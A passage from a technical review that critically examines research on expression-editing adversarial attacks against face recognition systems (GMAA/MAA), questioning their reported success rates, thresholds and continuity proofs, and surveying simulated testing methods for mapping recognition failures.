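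The choice of threshold can change the success rate a great deal. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026), an independent re-evaluation of adversarial privacy tools, reran AMT-GAN and measured a success rate of 30.2% at inherited thresholds and 14.1% at recalibrated ones. Recalibration would probably lower MAA's rate on MobileFace, because so many ordinary photographs pass there. It might raise the rates on IR152 and FaceNet with LFW, where hardly any ordinary photographs pass.

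### Training on several photographs of the target

In the state-set experiment, Li and colleagues trained each attack on one photograph of a young woman, called target \*, and tested it on that photograph and three others of her. Like the older attacks, MAA succeeded less often on the photographs it hadn't been trained on. On MobileFace, it succeeded 72.62% of the time against target \*, but only 43.44%, 33.08% and 29.56% of the time against the other three. On FaceNet, its success rate fell from 25.22% to between 11% and 14%.

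They then trained the attacks on a state set and always left out the photograph used for the test. Li and colleagues set out this arrangement in their conference slides: to test on target 1, they trained on the set without target 1. On that photograph, the change from MAA to GMAA raised the success rate from 11.43% to 17.84% on FaceNet and from 43.44% to 67.50% on MobileFace. (The caption of the results table assigns the 11.43% to the state-set version, but the table's own system of bold type assigns it to the single-photograph one.)

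The jump of 24 points on MobileFace is GMAA's largest. On target 2 the gain was only 8 points, from 33.08% to 41.24%. Averages over the three unseen photographs give a steadier picture:

| Attack | FaceNet, one photograph | FaceNet, state set | MobileFace, one photograph | MobileFace, state set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIP-IM | 9.1% | 15.8% | 38.2% | 54.2% |
| AMT-GAN | 9.6% | 15.5% | 26.5% | 44.5% |
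| MAA | 12.5% | 19.6% | 35.4% | 52.0% |

The state set added 6 to 7 points on FaceNet and 16 to 18 on MobileFace, whichever attack it was added to. On target 1 alone, it raised TIP-IM from 58.03% to 70.93% on MobileFace, above GMAA's 67.50%. So this part of GMAA's success doesn't depend on a continuous family of faces, because an attack that makes one noisy image at a time benefits about as much.

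On MobileFace, the state-set version of TIP-IM has a slightly higher average success rate than GMAA. The size of its lead is uncertain because Li and colleagues report its rate on target 3 as 42.43% in one table and 39.4% in another. With the lower figure, its average would be 53.2%, still just above GMAA's. On FaceNet, GMAA leads by almost 4 points.

Li and colleagues also tried sets with one, two or three photographs for each expression. GMAA's success rate on target 1 with MobileFace rose slightly, from 67.5% to 68.5% and then 69.3%. On target 3 it fell, from 47.2% to 45.6% and then 44.7%. They concluded that one photograph per expression is enough.

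This is expected from simple averaging, where nearly all the benefit comes from the first few photographs. In the invented example, a new photograph of Anna scored 0.62 against a single picture of her and about 0.76 against the centre of seven. It would score 0.77 against the centre of 14 and 0.78 against the centre of 21. GMAA's results also vary by up to 2.5 points with no clear pattern, which gives a rough idea of how much retraining the generator can change a rate. Li and colleagues report no error bars, so leads of a point or two in their tables, such as MAA's 0.8-point lead over SemanticAdv on MobileFace with CelebA-HQ, deserve little weight.

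It is unclear whether the variety of expressions matters or just the number of photographs. Every set contained a range of expressions, and nobody compared these sets with, say, seven neutral pictures taken on different days. The photographs come from the Radboud Faces Database, whose models posed under controlled conditions, so the unseen picture probably had the same lighting and camera as the training pictures. A passport photograph taken years earlier would differ in more ways, and the gain against it could well be smaller.

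### When the attacker has only one photograph

The test with a generated state set is closer to what most attackers would face. Li and colleagues built the set from one photograph of the target and tested on a different real photograph of the same person.

| Attack | FaceNet, one photograph | FaceNet, generated set | MobileFace, one photograph | MobileFace, generated set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIP-IM | 5.80% | 9.50% | 17.20% | 23.50% |
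| AMT-GAN | 4.04% | 8.27% | 9.82% | 12.45% |
| MAA | 6.60% | 10.60% | 13.50% | 21.60% |

The generated set did better in all six comparisons, but the success rates were low. GMAA succeeded about once in five attempts on MobileFace and once in ten on FaceNet. The gains were generally smaller than with real photographs, though the two experiments used different target photographs, so we can't tell from them how much worse the generated pictures are.

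MAA, also trained on a single photograph, reached 56.13% on MobileFace in the main CelebA-HQ test but only 13.50% here. The choice of target and the photographs available can evidently matter more than the choice of attack. The main comparison used only four pairs of target photographs, so its rates could change a good deal with four other people as targets.

### Scores from commercial services

Li and colleagues also submitted faces to two commercial face-comparison services, which return a confidence score instead of an embedding. MAA's faces received the highest average score of any attack on both collections. This is useful evidence of transfer, but the success rate is unknown because Li and colleagues didn't report how many faces would have passed at any threshold.

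A method's lead on this measure can also depend heavily on the service. In a similar test by Hu and colleagues, AMT-GAN scored 64.58 to the runner-up's 61.99 on one service and 53.53 to 32.37 on another.

Li and colleagues compared MAA's scores for happy, angry, sad, surprised and neutral faces and found that the expression made little difference. The choice of image collection mattered more. No common expression therefore seems to make the attack fail on average. The result also fits the view that the expression contributes little to the match.

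### Does the continuous family make the attack stronger?

Li and colleagues claim that the family of faces also acts as augmentation and strengthens the attack. Their evidence is that MAA outperforms its rivals in the main comparison, but MAA also differs from them in many other ways, so its lead could have another cause.

The attacks differ in how far they may change the photograph. Li and colleagues gave the noise attacks a budget of 12, which lets each colour value move by less than 5% of the range on the usual scale from 0 to 255. MAA has no such limit and can repaint a mouth or reshape a cheek. Larger changes give any attack more room to raise the score, so TIP-IM's results on MobileFace are more striking given its limit, and a larger budget would probably have raised its other rates too.

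Li and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that unrestricted attacks have no perturbation budget to match, and that appearance can be judged separately. That is reasonable, but they judge appearance only by showing example pictures, without viewer ratings or a numerical score. The choice of score would also matter. Hu and colleagues found that TIP-IM's images stayed closer to the originals than AMT-GAN's (SSIM 0.921 against 0.787), while AMT-GAN's were closer to real photographs as a group. Without an agreed measure of how strange a face may look, nobody can say whether MAA succeeds more often for the same amount of visible change.

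AMT-GAN and SemanticAdv are fairer comparisons for MAA because neither has a pixel budget. MAA beat both on every recogniser in both collections, usually by a wide margin. But AMT-GAN also uses a different network and learns from make-up photographs, and Hu and colleagues report that it works better on images of women. SemanticAdv optimises one edit at a time. MAA could therefore beat them because its generator is better trained, and might do so even without a family of expressions.

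A direct test would train the same generator with the same surrogates, targets and loss weights, but always request the expression already in the photograph. If the success rate fell, the varied expressions would explain part of the gain. Li and colleagues' paper doesn't include this test. *Supplementary Materials of Discrete Point-wise Attack Is Not Enough* removes the AU predictor and the local editors in turn, but measures the effect on expression accuracy and appearance, not on attack success. The conference slides also list a study of "different expressions", but varying the expression at test time can't show the effect of training with varied expressions.

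Random expressions could help or hurt the attack. They might force the generator to find alterations that still work when the face moves, and these might transfer better. But the generator also has to learn a suitable alteration for every expression, and any capacity it uses to make smiles realistic is unavailable for the attack.

If the family helped an attack carry over to new photographs of the target, MAA should lose less of its success rate than the older attacks when the photograph changes. In Li and colleagues' own figures for the three unseen photographs, MAA kept on average 49% of its success rate on MobileFace, while AMT-GAN kept 47% and TIP-IM 44%. On FaceNet, MAA again kept 49%, but AMT-GAN kept 60% and TIP-IM 51%. These ratios show no sign of an advantage from the family, though it could still help with transfer between recognisers, which they don't measure.

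The closest thing to the missing test comes from a different attack. In *Machine Pareidolia*, Le and Woo (2026) fine-tuned a diffusion model so that its output matched a target's embedding and also looked surprised. They then removed the requirement to look surprised. Against IR152, with one target and a FAR of 0.01, the attack succeeded 80.3% of the time with the requirement and 85.0% without it. At a FAR of 0.001, the gap widened slightly, to 60.5% against 67.0%. The requirement did improve the images, lowering their Fréchet inception distance (FID) from 24.1 to 21.5. FID measures how far a group of images departs statistically from real ones.

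Le and Woo say their attack exploits recognisers' tendency to misread subtle changes of emotion, but their own test suggests that the expression mainly disguises the alteration and slightly reduces the attack's success. The test can't show whether the same is true of GMAA, because Le and Woo's model learns a single expression and so provides no variety that could act as augmentation. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that adding an expression makes an attack stronger by default.

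### Re-runs and later comparisons

Nobody appears to have published an independent re-run of GMAA, and later papers tend to leave it out of their comparisons. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Identity Manipulation for Facial Privacy Protection* (2025) includes PGD, TIP-IM, AMT-GAN and several newer attacks, but not GMAA. Le and Woo also omit it, even though their attack also edits expressions. Their table repeats Hu and colleagues' 2022 figures for TIP-IM and AMT-GAN to the second decimal place, so it doesn't independently test those attacks either.

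Comparing results across papers can't replace a direct comparison, because the same attack gets very different results in different papers. Hu and colleagues measured TIP-IM's success on CelebA-HQ at 40.74% on FaceNet and 48.72% on MobileFace, while Li and colleagues measured 14.46% and 65.36%. AMT-GAN averaged 44.9% over the four recognisers in Hu and colleagues' tests and 27.9% in Li and colleagues'. MAA's average of 41.2% is therefore below AMT-GAN's in the first set of tests but above it in the second.

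Differences in how the attacks were tested explain some of the gap. Hu and colleagues used 1,000 test faces and different targets, and more of their unaltered photographs passed on three of the four recognisers, which suggests that those targets were easier to match. *Towards Face Encryption by Generating Adversarial Identity Masks* (2020) introduced TIP-IM, which is designed to work with several targets at once, and found that the method of combining them affected the results. Aiming TIP-IM at one photograph may therefore understate what it can do. There is less reason to think that Li and colleagues handicapped AMT-GAN, since the 30.2% that *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* measured at inherited thresholds is close to their average, although the images were different.

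The same re-evaluation is a stronger reason to doubt published success rates. It ran the released code of DiffAM, a make-up attack based on a diffusion model, and obtained a success rate of 31.6%, while the original paper had reported 75.79%. Its scoring method and DiffAM's own agreed to within about a point for each target when applied to the same images, so the discrepancy must have arisen when the code generated the faces. GMAA has not been checked this way, but Li and colleagues have released their code, so another group could repeat the main tests and add a version with a fixed expression.

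## Is every face in the sequence adversarial?

Li and colleagues offer a proof that the faces their generator makes from one photograph form a continuous manifold on which every face is adversarial. Their tests can't confirm this, because they measure success rates on one random expression per photograph and report scores for several expressions only as averages. The proof also has gaps, although a weaker result can be proved.

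### The theorem

Let M be the set of all faces G(x, μ) that the generator makes from Ben's photograph x. Li and colleagues call M a continuous adversarial space if it is a subspace of the space of images and every image in it is an adversarial version of x. They state in their first theorem that GMAA's generator produces a manifold that meets both conditions.

The first condition is very weak. In topology, any set of points is a subspace of the space that contains it, so two unrelated photographs would qualify. Under the narrower definition in linear algebra, no family of faces could qualify, because a linear subspace always includes the blank image in which every value is zero. The proof is meant to establish a stronger property, a homeomorphism between M and the space V of AU vectors, which is a one-to-one match that is continuous in both directions. Close expressions then give close images,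 and vice versa.

The argument relies on P, the AU predictor that GMAA trains to estimate the expression in an image.

1. **The match is one-to-one.** Suppose two AU vectors, μ and ν, give the same image. P has only one output for that image. If that output is always the requested vector, it equals both μ and ν, so they are the same vector.
2. **The match is continuous.** Li and colleagues define the distance between two images as d(x₁, x₂) = |P(x₁) − P(x₂)|. If P always recovers the requested vector, the distance between G(x, μ) and G(x, ν) is exactly |μ − ν|. A small change in one is then a small change in the other.
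3. **Every face is adversarial.** The attack loss influences every face during training, and Li and colleagues conclude that every face is adversarial when the model is "well-trained".

A second theorem adds that neighbouring faces in M have similar expressions. With this definition of distance, it could hardly be otherwise.

### What the proof takes for granted

The first two steps require P to recover the requested vector exactly. Training penalises the squared error but doesn't guarantee exact recovery. When Li and colleagues checked the finished faces with OpenFace, the mean squared error was 0.358. OpenFace is a different network from P, so P's error may be smaller.

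A weaker version of the first step holds if P's error never exceeds some number e. Two vectors that give the same image are then at most 2e apart, since each lies within e of P's output for that image. A scowl and a grin whose vectors are farther apart than that must give different images, though two similar smiles might give the same one. This requires a limit on P's largest error, which an average error doesn't provide.

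The choice of distance is a more serious problem. A generator could edit Ben's expression perfectly but put a hat on him as soon as his smile passes the halfway point. The predictor could still predict the right expression from every image, so the first two steps would still hold. The distance between the last face without the hat and the first face with it would be almost zero, so the generator would count as continuous. This distance compares only the images' AU vectors, so it ignores everything other than expression, including whatever makes a recogniser identify the face as Anna.

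The third step is asserted without proof. Whether a face is adversarial depends on the recogniser and the threshold, and the definition specifies neither. On the held-out FaceNet, only 18.91% of MAA's faces from CelebA-HQ succeeded, so most were not adversarial for that recogniser. The claim might be meant only for the surrogates, but Li and colleagues don't report success rates on those, and the average loss can be low even if the attack fails at particular expressions. If "well-trained" means that every face succeeds, the theorem is circular.

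### What continuity does guarantee

The smoothness of the sequence can be proved without the predictor. A neural network is a chain of layers, and nearly all layers in common use are continuous functions. A chain of continuous functions is itself continuous, so Ben's face varies continuously with μ in ordinary pixel distance. His hat would have to fade in. (Saving the images rounds each pixel to a whole number, so stored frames do differ by tiny jumps.)

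A homeomorphism also requires the generator to be one-to-one and V to be compact, which here means bounded and including its own boundary. V is compact when every muscle strength runs from 0 to 1 inclusive. Under these conditions, a standard result in topology guarantees that the reverse match, from images to expressions, is also continuous.

Wrapping the numbers from 0 up to, but not including, 1 once around a circle gives each number its own point. But the points for 0 and 0.999 lie side by side, so a tiny step on the circle can jump from one end of the range to the other. Adding 1 closes the range, but 0 and 1 then share a point, so the match is no longer one-to-one.

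GMAA's generator has not been proven to be one-to-one, and whether it is may depend on the photograph. If Ben wears dark glasses, narrowing his eyes might not change the image, so two different expressions would produce the same face. His smile would still vary smoothly, because a smooth sequence only requires the generator to be continuous.

Continuity also sets no limit on how steeply the images change. Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, use a stricter definition for generators, which for two latent codes z and z′ reads

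(1/C) · |z − z′| ≤ d(G(z), G(z′)) ≤ C · |z − z′|

where C is a constant and d measures how much the meaning of the image changes. The right-hand side limits the speed of change, and the left-hand side ensures that different codes give different images. Off-the-shelf generators did not behave this way, and Yuan and colleagues saw sharp changes in content between neighbouring codes. They retrained the generators slightly to smooth them out.

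Even when the faces at both ends of a sequence are good, those in between can be poor. In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026), straight lines between latent codes of the StyleGAN2 image generator passed through warped images with ambiguous content. GMAA may do better because it trains on random expressions from the whole range. Li and colleagues' example sequence looks smooth, but they don't measure how fast the images or the scores change along it.

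### From one success to a neighbourhood

The recogniser is a chain of layers too, so the similarity score s(μ) varies continuously with the expression. Suppose the score has a Lipschitz constant L, meaning that it changes by at most L for each unit of distance between AU vectors. If a face's score exceeds the threshold by m, every expression less than m/L away also succeeds, because the score can't fall far enough to reach the threshold.

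Say that Ben scores 0.34 with a half-smile, the threshold is 0.24 and L is 0.5. The margin is 0.10, so the guaranteed radius is

0.10 / 0.5 = 0.2

In the earlier example, the full smile raised the cheeks to 0.8 and the corners of the lips to 1.0, so it is √(0.8² + 1.0²) ≈ 1.28 from the neutral face. The guarantee therefore covers the sweep from about a third to about two-thirds of the full smile. It also covers small movements of any other muscle, such as raising the eyebrows by less than 0.2.

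The same reasoning applies to the faces between two tested frames. If the frames have margins m₁ and m₂ and are a distance h apart, every face between them succeeds as long as m₁ + m₂ > Lh. Five evenly spaced frames from neutral to full smile would be 0.32 apart. If each scored 0.34, the margins of any two neighboring frames would add up to 0.20, which is more than the Lh of 0.16. Testing those five frames would then be enough to prove that the whole sweep succeeds.

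This argument comes from research on defences. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) used it to guarantee that no alteration within a radius of the margin divided by √2 · L could change a classifier's answer. The √2 appears because a classifier compares two scores, which can move towards each other. A face recogniser compares one score with a fixed threshold, so the factor drops out. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that such a guarantee establishes that a decision is stable, not that it is correct, and in this case the stable decision is the incorrect one that Ben is Anna.

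L is hard to find. According to Brau and colleagues, networks made of standard layers, other than attention layers, always have a Lipschitz constant, but ordinary training leaves its value unknown. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives an upper bound, which is usually far too high. If each of 50 layers could at most double a difference, the bound would be about 10¹⁵, even if the whole network never amplified a difference by nearly that much. Using that value for L would make Ben's guaranteed radius too small to be useful.

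Estimating L from a sequence of scores has the opposite problem, because the estimate can be too low. If two frames 0.1 apart score 0.34 and 0.31, L must be at least 0.3, but the score could drop more steeply between other frames. Without a known L, the margin m can't be used to work out the size of the neighbourhood. If L is all that is known about the network, m/L is the largest radius that can be guaranteed. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) shows this for classifiers. The true region of success may be much larger, but proving that takes more information about the network.

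This argument is not specific to GMAA. A noisy image from PGD or TIP-IM that passes the threshold by any margin also has nearby images that succeed, including versions with a very slightly different smile. GMAA could differ in how far its family of successful images extends, from a barely visible twitch to the full range of expressions.

### Successes with a gap between them

The expressions at which Ben passes form an open set, meaning that any expression close enough to a successful one also succeeds. But expressions that fail can still lie between two that succeed. Ben could score 0.31 with a neutral face, 0.21 with a half-smile and 0.29 with a grin. At a threshold of 0.24, the neutral face and the grin succeed and the half-smile fails, even though the score changes continuously across the sweep.

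An image classifier can fail when a photograph is rotated to certain angles, yet be correct at angles between them. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) rotated photographs by up to 30 degrees in either direction and found that the set of angles at which a classifier failed was "nonconvex and not contiguous". In a wider test that included small shifts of the image, only a small number of the transformations fooled the classifier for most images, but 20% or more did for a significant fraction of images.

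Hamdi and Ghanem (2019), in *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, plotted classifiers' confidence as a virtual camera moved around 3D objects. A small change of angle took one network's confidence in the label "teapot" from 100% to almost 0%. They also found "traps", small pockets of failure inside regions where the network was otherwise very confident. An adversarial sequence could contain the reverse, a narrow range of expressions at which the recogniser correctly rejects Ben, and testing only a few widely spaced frames would probably miss it.

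A gap on the straight line between two expressions doesn't prove that they are separate, since a route through a third expression might avoid the gap.

### What a 60% success rate leaves open

MAA's best success rate on CelebA-HQ was 60.40%, against IRSE50. We can infer little about whole sequences from such a rate. The table illustrates this with four invented patterns, each with ten frames per face and a pooled rate of exactly 60%.

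| Pattern of success | All ten frames succeed | At least one frame succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Each frame succeeds or fails independently | 0.6% of faces | 99.99% of faces |
| Half the faces have a 90% chance on each frame, the other half 30% | 17% | 98.6% |
| Success depends only on the face | 60% | 60% |
| Every face succeeds on exactly six frames | 0% | 100% |

The first row follows from multiplying probabilities: 0.6¹⁰ is about 0.006, and 1 − 0.4¹⁰ is about 0.9999. In the third row, a face that succeeds once always succeeds, so adding frames doesn't change the results. In the last row, no face has a fully adversarial sequence.

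The theorem claims success for every face in the family, so it concerns the middle column. The right-hand column matters more for assessing the risk from an attacker who can choose among expressions. A pooled rate of 60% does not determine the value in either column.

The scores of closely spaced frames are unlikely to be completely independent, because continuity means neighbours will nearly always have almost the same score. But continuity doesn't show how far apart two expressions must be before their results diverge. The commercial services' similar average scores for different expressions don't show this either, because the averages could look the same even if one person failed when grinning and another when frowning.

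The supplement comes closer to answering the question, with five examples in which Li and colleagues made several MAA faces from the same photograph and averaged their scores. On one commercial service the averages ranged from 54.88 to 72.84, so the results vary with the photograph and the target. But an average doesn't show the lowest score in each set, which would reveal whether any of its faces failed.

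Measurements on image classifiers show how much the pattern can differ in practice. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* tested classifiers on one random rotation and shift of each image, on the worst of ten random ones, and on a grid of 775 combinations. Here a correct answer stands for a successful attack, and the middle columns correspond to all ten frames succeeding. The third column is calculated from the second by assuming independence.

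| Image collection | Correct on one random version | All ten correct, if independent | All ten correct, measured | Correct on the whole grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 94.23% | 55% | 73.32% | 26.02% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 60.93% | 0.7% | 20.13% | 2.80% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 63.39% | 1.0% | 47.83% | 31.42% |

The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers had nearly the same success rate on one random version, but the ImageNet classifier's rate was more than twice as high on ten versions and eleven times as high on the whole grid. MAA's 60.40% could reflect a pattern like either classifier's.

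### Measuring success along the whole path

The missing measurement is the success rate along densely sampled paths, reported separately for each face. For every test photograph, a researcher would choose several paths between expressions, render many frames along each, and use a held-out recogniser to compare every frame with an unseen photograph of the target. The results would give the share of each path that succeeds, the lowest score on it, and the number and length of its unbroken successful stretches. The share alone would not distinguish a face that succeeds along 70% of a path in one stretch from one that does so in five short pieces.

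Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, offer a model for this kind of reporting. They collected 3,139 sets of nearly identical video frames and counted a classifier as correct on a set only if it classified every frame correctly. Median accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on one collection and 10 on the other. People had first checked all the frames and removed about a fifth of the pairs because the scene had changed too much or the label was wrong. An adversarial sequence needs a similar check that every frame still looks like Ben. Otherwise, a frame could count as a successful attack because the generator had drawn somebody else.

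Paths are a compromise because the whole family has too many faces to test on a grid. Ten settings for each of 12 action units would already make a trillion. Hamdi and Ghanem avoid this problem by growing a box around a starting point and using its volume to measure robustness. But they require high average confidence with little variation inside the box, which is weaker than success at every point.

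A researcher can check whether the frames are dense enough by adding more and seeing whether the results change. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) did this for rotations and shifts, and a finer grid of 7,500 combinations lowered accuracy only slightly. If 200 frames drawn at random from a path are all adversarial, then with 95% confidence at least 98.5% of the path is adversarial, though it could still contain a narrow gap where the attack fails.

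Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, developed a way to rule out such gaps. They computed latent codes for a photograph of a face and its mirror image, and took the straight line between the codes, along which the head appears to turn. They followed the entire line through the image generator and a second network that detects 40 attributes, such as baldness. Layers made of linear pieces turn a straight line into a chain of shorter segments, each representing a known share of the original line. When the chain grew too long, the method enclosed some segments in boxes, which made the final limits less precise but kept them valid.

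In the worst case among the models compared, 32 of the 40 attributes provably stayed the same throughout the turn. On another path, which gave a man a moustache, the detector's beard classification stayed the same for between 83.52% and 83.53% of the path. Replacing "has no beard" with "matches Anna above the threshold" would give the figure that is missing for GMAA.

Size is the main obstacle. Mirman and colleagues worked with 64-by-64-pixel images and about 100,000 artificial neurons in total, and current recognisers are much larger. Yuan and colleagues later developed a method that can also calculate the share of a path on one side of a decision boundary, and applied it to face recognition. But the method requires retraining the generator to make it smoother, so the certified generator would not be exactly the one that produced the attack.

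A test that sampled 200 frames for each of 1,000 photographs would be practical, because GMAA's generator makes each of the 200,000 faces in a single pass. The test should include a simple baseline, since any attack that succeeds with a margin survives some change of expression. For example, a researcher could compute one noise pattern for Ben's neutral face and add it unchanged to ordinary edits of his smile. If those images fooled the face recognition system along as much of the path as GMAA's did, training on random expressions would have done little to widen the range over which the attack works.

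## Do recognition failures form connected regions?

GMAA's generator adds its own alteration to every face. If a recogniser failed along a whole sequence, the generator's training could be the cause, rather than a broad weakness to changes of expression. In *Simulated Adversarial Testing of Face Recognition Models*, Ruiz, Kortylewski and colleagues (2022) used no attacking generator. They rendered faces from a 3D face model, which builds a head from numerical settings, and searched for pairs of images of the same synthetic person that a recogniser fails to match.

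These failures are false rejections, whereas GMAA is designed to cause false acceptances. In the running example, the search looks for a picture of Anna that the recogniser fails to match to another picture of her. Both pictures come from the same 3D head, so nobody has to judge whether they show the same person. The search can change only the model's settings, which leaves little room for hiding a pattern in the pixels. But a recogniser could reject Anna over a wide range of poses without accepting Ben in any of them, so a region of false rejections doesn't show that impersonation also works over a region.

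### Searching for a failing face

The vector ψ lists the n settings that the search may change. If failures are rare, random draws of ψ will mostly produce pairs that the recogniser accepts. Ruiz and colleagues therefore use a policy-gradient method, a form of trial-and-error learning that shifts the draws toward settings with lower similarity scores. The method uses only the scores, so the tester doesn't have to know how the recogniser computes them.

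The "policy" is a probability distribution over ψ. In a common version, it is a bell curve with mean m and a fixed width σ. Each round draws K vectors, renders and scores the pairs, and moves the mean by

Δm = η · (1/K) Σ (R_k − b)(ψ_k − m) / σ²

R_k is the reward for the kth draw, which here could be the negative of the similarity score. The baseline b is typically an average reward, and η sets the step size. The update moves the mean toward draws with above-average rewards and away from those with below-average rewards.

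Suppose the only setting is yaw, the angle by which the head turns left or right, and the mean is 10°. Four draws at 5°, 9°, 12° and 16° give invented similarity scores of 0.60, 0.56, 0.50 and 0.42, which average 0.52. The mean moves toward 12° and 16°, which scored below the average, and away from 5° and 9°, which scored above it. Both effects increase the mean, so the next round draws larger angles. The search continues until a pair fails or the rounds run out.

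Accuracy on the simulated pairs was 99% under random sampling. Ruiz and colleagues report that it fell to 36% when the search controlled 30 parameters. With 62 parameters, accuracy fell to between 34% and 58% across four networks.

These percentages don't all measure the same thing. Under random sampling, accuracy is the share of image pairs that the recogniser accepts. But one result reports 51 failures and an accuracy of 49%, which is consistent with 100 separate searches, 51 of which found a failing pair. The 49% therefore means that about half the searches found no failing pair, not that the recogniser rejected half the images.

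The 51 failures took 12,587 trials, or about 126 per search. Counting failures per trial gives a fairer comparison with random sampling:

| Method | Failures | Trials | Failures per 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 1 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| Random sampling from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution | 7 | 1,000 | 7.0 |
| Policy-gradient search | 51 | 12,587 | 4.1 |

The search found failures at about four times the rate of the first random test, a much smaller advantage than the accuracies suggest, and at a lower rate than the Gaussian draws. The factor of four is uncertain because the random test found only one failure in 1,000. The 95% confidence interval for that test runs from about 0.03 to 5.6 failures per 1,000, which includes the search's rate. Ruiz and colleagues also don't state K. If their trials are rounds of K pairs, the search rendered more images than the table implies,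 and its rate per image is lower.

The search may still be more useful than its rate of finding failures suggests. If each run stops at its first failure, as the counts imply, nearly all its trials happen on the way to that failure. Further samples near it would probably fail much more often, though the failures would resemble one another. Mapping a region takes only one failure to start from, but scattered random failures might be more useful for surveying a recogniser's different weaknesses.

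### From one failure to a region

To explore the surroundings of a failing vector, Ruiz and colleagues use a flood-fill, which works like the tool that fills an area with colour in a paint program. They lay a grid around the failing vector and proceed as follows:

1. Test the 2n neighbours, one step up and one step down in each of the n settings.
2. Keep the neighbours that fail and drop those that the recogniser accepts.
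3. Do the same from each point just kept, skipping points already tested, until no new failures turn up.

The points kept make up the adversarial region, a connected set of settings at which the recogniser fails.

The table below gives invented scores for pairs of images of Anna, one from the front and one with her head at the yaw and downward tilt shown. At a threshold of 0.40, the recogniser rejects the pairs in bold.

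| Tilt | Yaw 0° | Yaw 15° | Yaw 30° | Yaw 45° | Yaw 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.46 | **0.38** |
| 10° | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.46 | **0.37** | 0.43 |
| 20° | 0.54 | 0.44 | **0.36** | **0.33** | 0.42 |
| 30° | 0.50 | 0.43 | **0.38** | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Suppose the search has found the failure at 45° yaw and 20° tilt, which scores 0.33. This point has four neighbours because there are two settings. The ones to its left (0.36) and above it (0.37) fail, while those to its right (0.42) and below it (0.41) pass. The flood-fill then finds one more failure (0.38), directly below the point that scored 0.36. The remaining neighbours all pass, so it stops with a region of four failures after testing 11 of the 20 points.

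The search never tests the failure at 60° yaw and 0° tilt, which touches the region only at a corner. A search from a different starting point could find it as a second region. At a threshold of 0.45, however, 11 points would fail and form a single connected region, so the number of regions depends on the threshold as well as the network.

A flood-fill tests only the region and its border, so it needs far fewer tests than a full grid. But the region can still be enormous. With 62 settings, each point has only 124 neighbours, but a region three grid points wide in every setting would contain 3⁶² points, or about 4 × 10²⁹.

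Ruiz and colleagues tested four networks for adversarial regions, varying two parameters, and found one region in one network. This shows that such regions can exist, but it gives little support to their hypothesis that failures of this kind usually lie in connected regions. Two parameters may also be too few to reach most failures, since the searches over 62 parameters found failing pairs for all four networks.

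If the score varies continuously with the settings, every clear failure has failing neighbours, just as every clear GMAA success has successful neighbours. Measuring how far the regions extend, and in how many directions, would be more useful than showing that such neighbours exist.

A grid can't fully show whether failures are connected, because the faces between its points are untested, as are those between widely spaced frames in a GMAA sequence. In the table, the two neighbouring failures at 20° tilt are 15° apart and miss the threshold by only 0.04 and 0.07. Elsewhere, the score changes by 0.11 over 10°, so a narrow band of accepted faces could lie between the two failures.

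### Other maps of failure

Hamdi and Ghanem had already used their boxes in 2019 to look for connected regions in object classifiers. The method adjusts the sides of a box by comparing the network's confidence inside it with its confidence in a surrounding border. Replacing the confidence f with 1 − f turns a search for robust regions into one for adversarial regions. A box can't follow an irregular outline as a flood-fill can. The method also evaluates the network at every corner, and the number of corners doubles with each added setting, from four for two settings to about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ for 62.

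Their comparison of networks also suggests that ordinary accuracy is a poor substitute for such maps, since InceptionV3 was more accurate than ResNet50 but less robust to changes in camera angle.

*PoseExaminer* (Liu, Kortylewski and Yuille, 2023), the closest successor to the face study, tested programs that estimate the positions of a person's joints from an image. It ran 320 policy-gradient searches at once and rewarded them for staying apart, so that they would find different failures. Between 75.3% and 97.5% of the searches succeeded, depending on the program. Like the accuracies in the face study, these are percentages of searches, not images.

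Each failure then became the starting point for a box spanning 63 joint angles. Liu and colleagues widened the box one joint at a time, drawing sample poses from just beyond its edge. They moved the edge outward only if every sample was physically possible and produced an average joint error above 90 millimetres. To check the finished boxes, they drew 200 new poses from each. Only 0.4% to 1.3% of these poses, again depending on the program, were not failures.

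This is much stronger evidence for extended regions than the two-parameter face test. It covers hundreds of failures and many dimensions, and the final check uses random points rather than those used to build the box. The box could still contain narrow gaps, and estimating joint positions is a different task from deciding whether two faces match. The result makes large failure regions in face recognisers more plausible but doesn't show that they exist.

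Another approach learns where failures are common without drawing a boundary around them. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) fits a mixture of bell curves to the viewpoints that fool an object classifier, then trains the classifier on images from those viewpoints. The paper uses a mixture to obtain more diverse failures for training. Such a distribution can favour viewpoints that cause failures even if harmless ones lie among them, so it doesn't show that the failures form a connected region.

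The maps available for face recognisers are narrower. *MorphGAN* (2020) describes a generator that varies one dimension of pose or expression in regular steps, so a tester can plot how recognition declines along a line through the space of settings. *Adversarial Relighting Against Face Recognition* (2021) searches for natural-looking light that fools a recogniser. The researchers also recreated the light physically with a precise lighting device. They found that particular directions and strengths of light pose a threat, but the attack computes a suitable light for each face and doesn't show how far the surrounding failures extend. No study up to 2026 appears to have repeated the flood-fill on face recognisers with more parameters or more networks. Searches in StyleGAN's latent space explore related questions with more realistic faces.

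### Do simulated failures predict failures on photographs?

A failure region found with simulated faces might be caused by the simulator. Rendered skin, hair and shadows differ from those in photographs, and a recogniser may handle them badly even if it handles photographs well. Ruiz and colleagues addressed this concern with a control experiment in which they deliberately created a weakness and checked whether simulated faces would reveal it.

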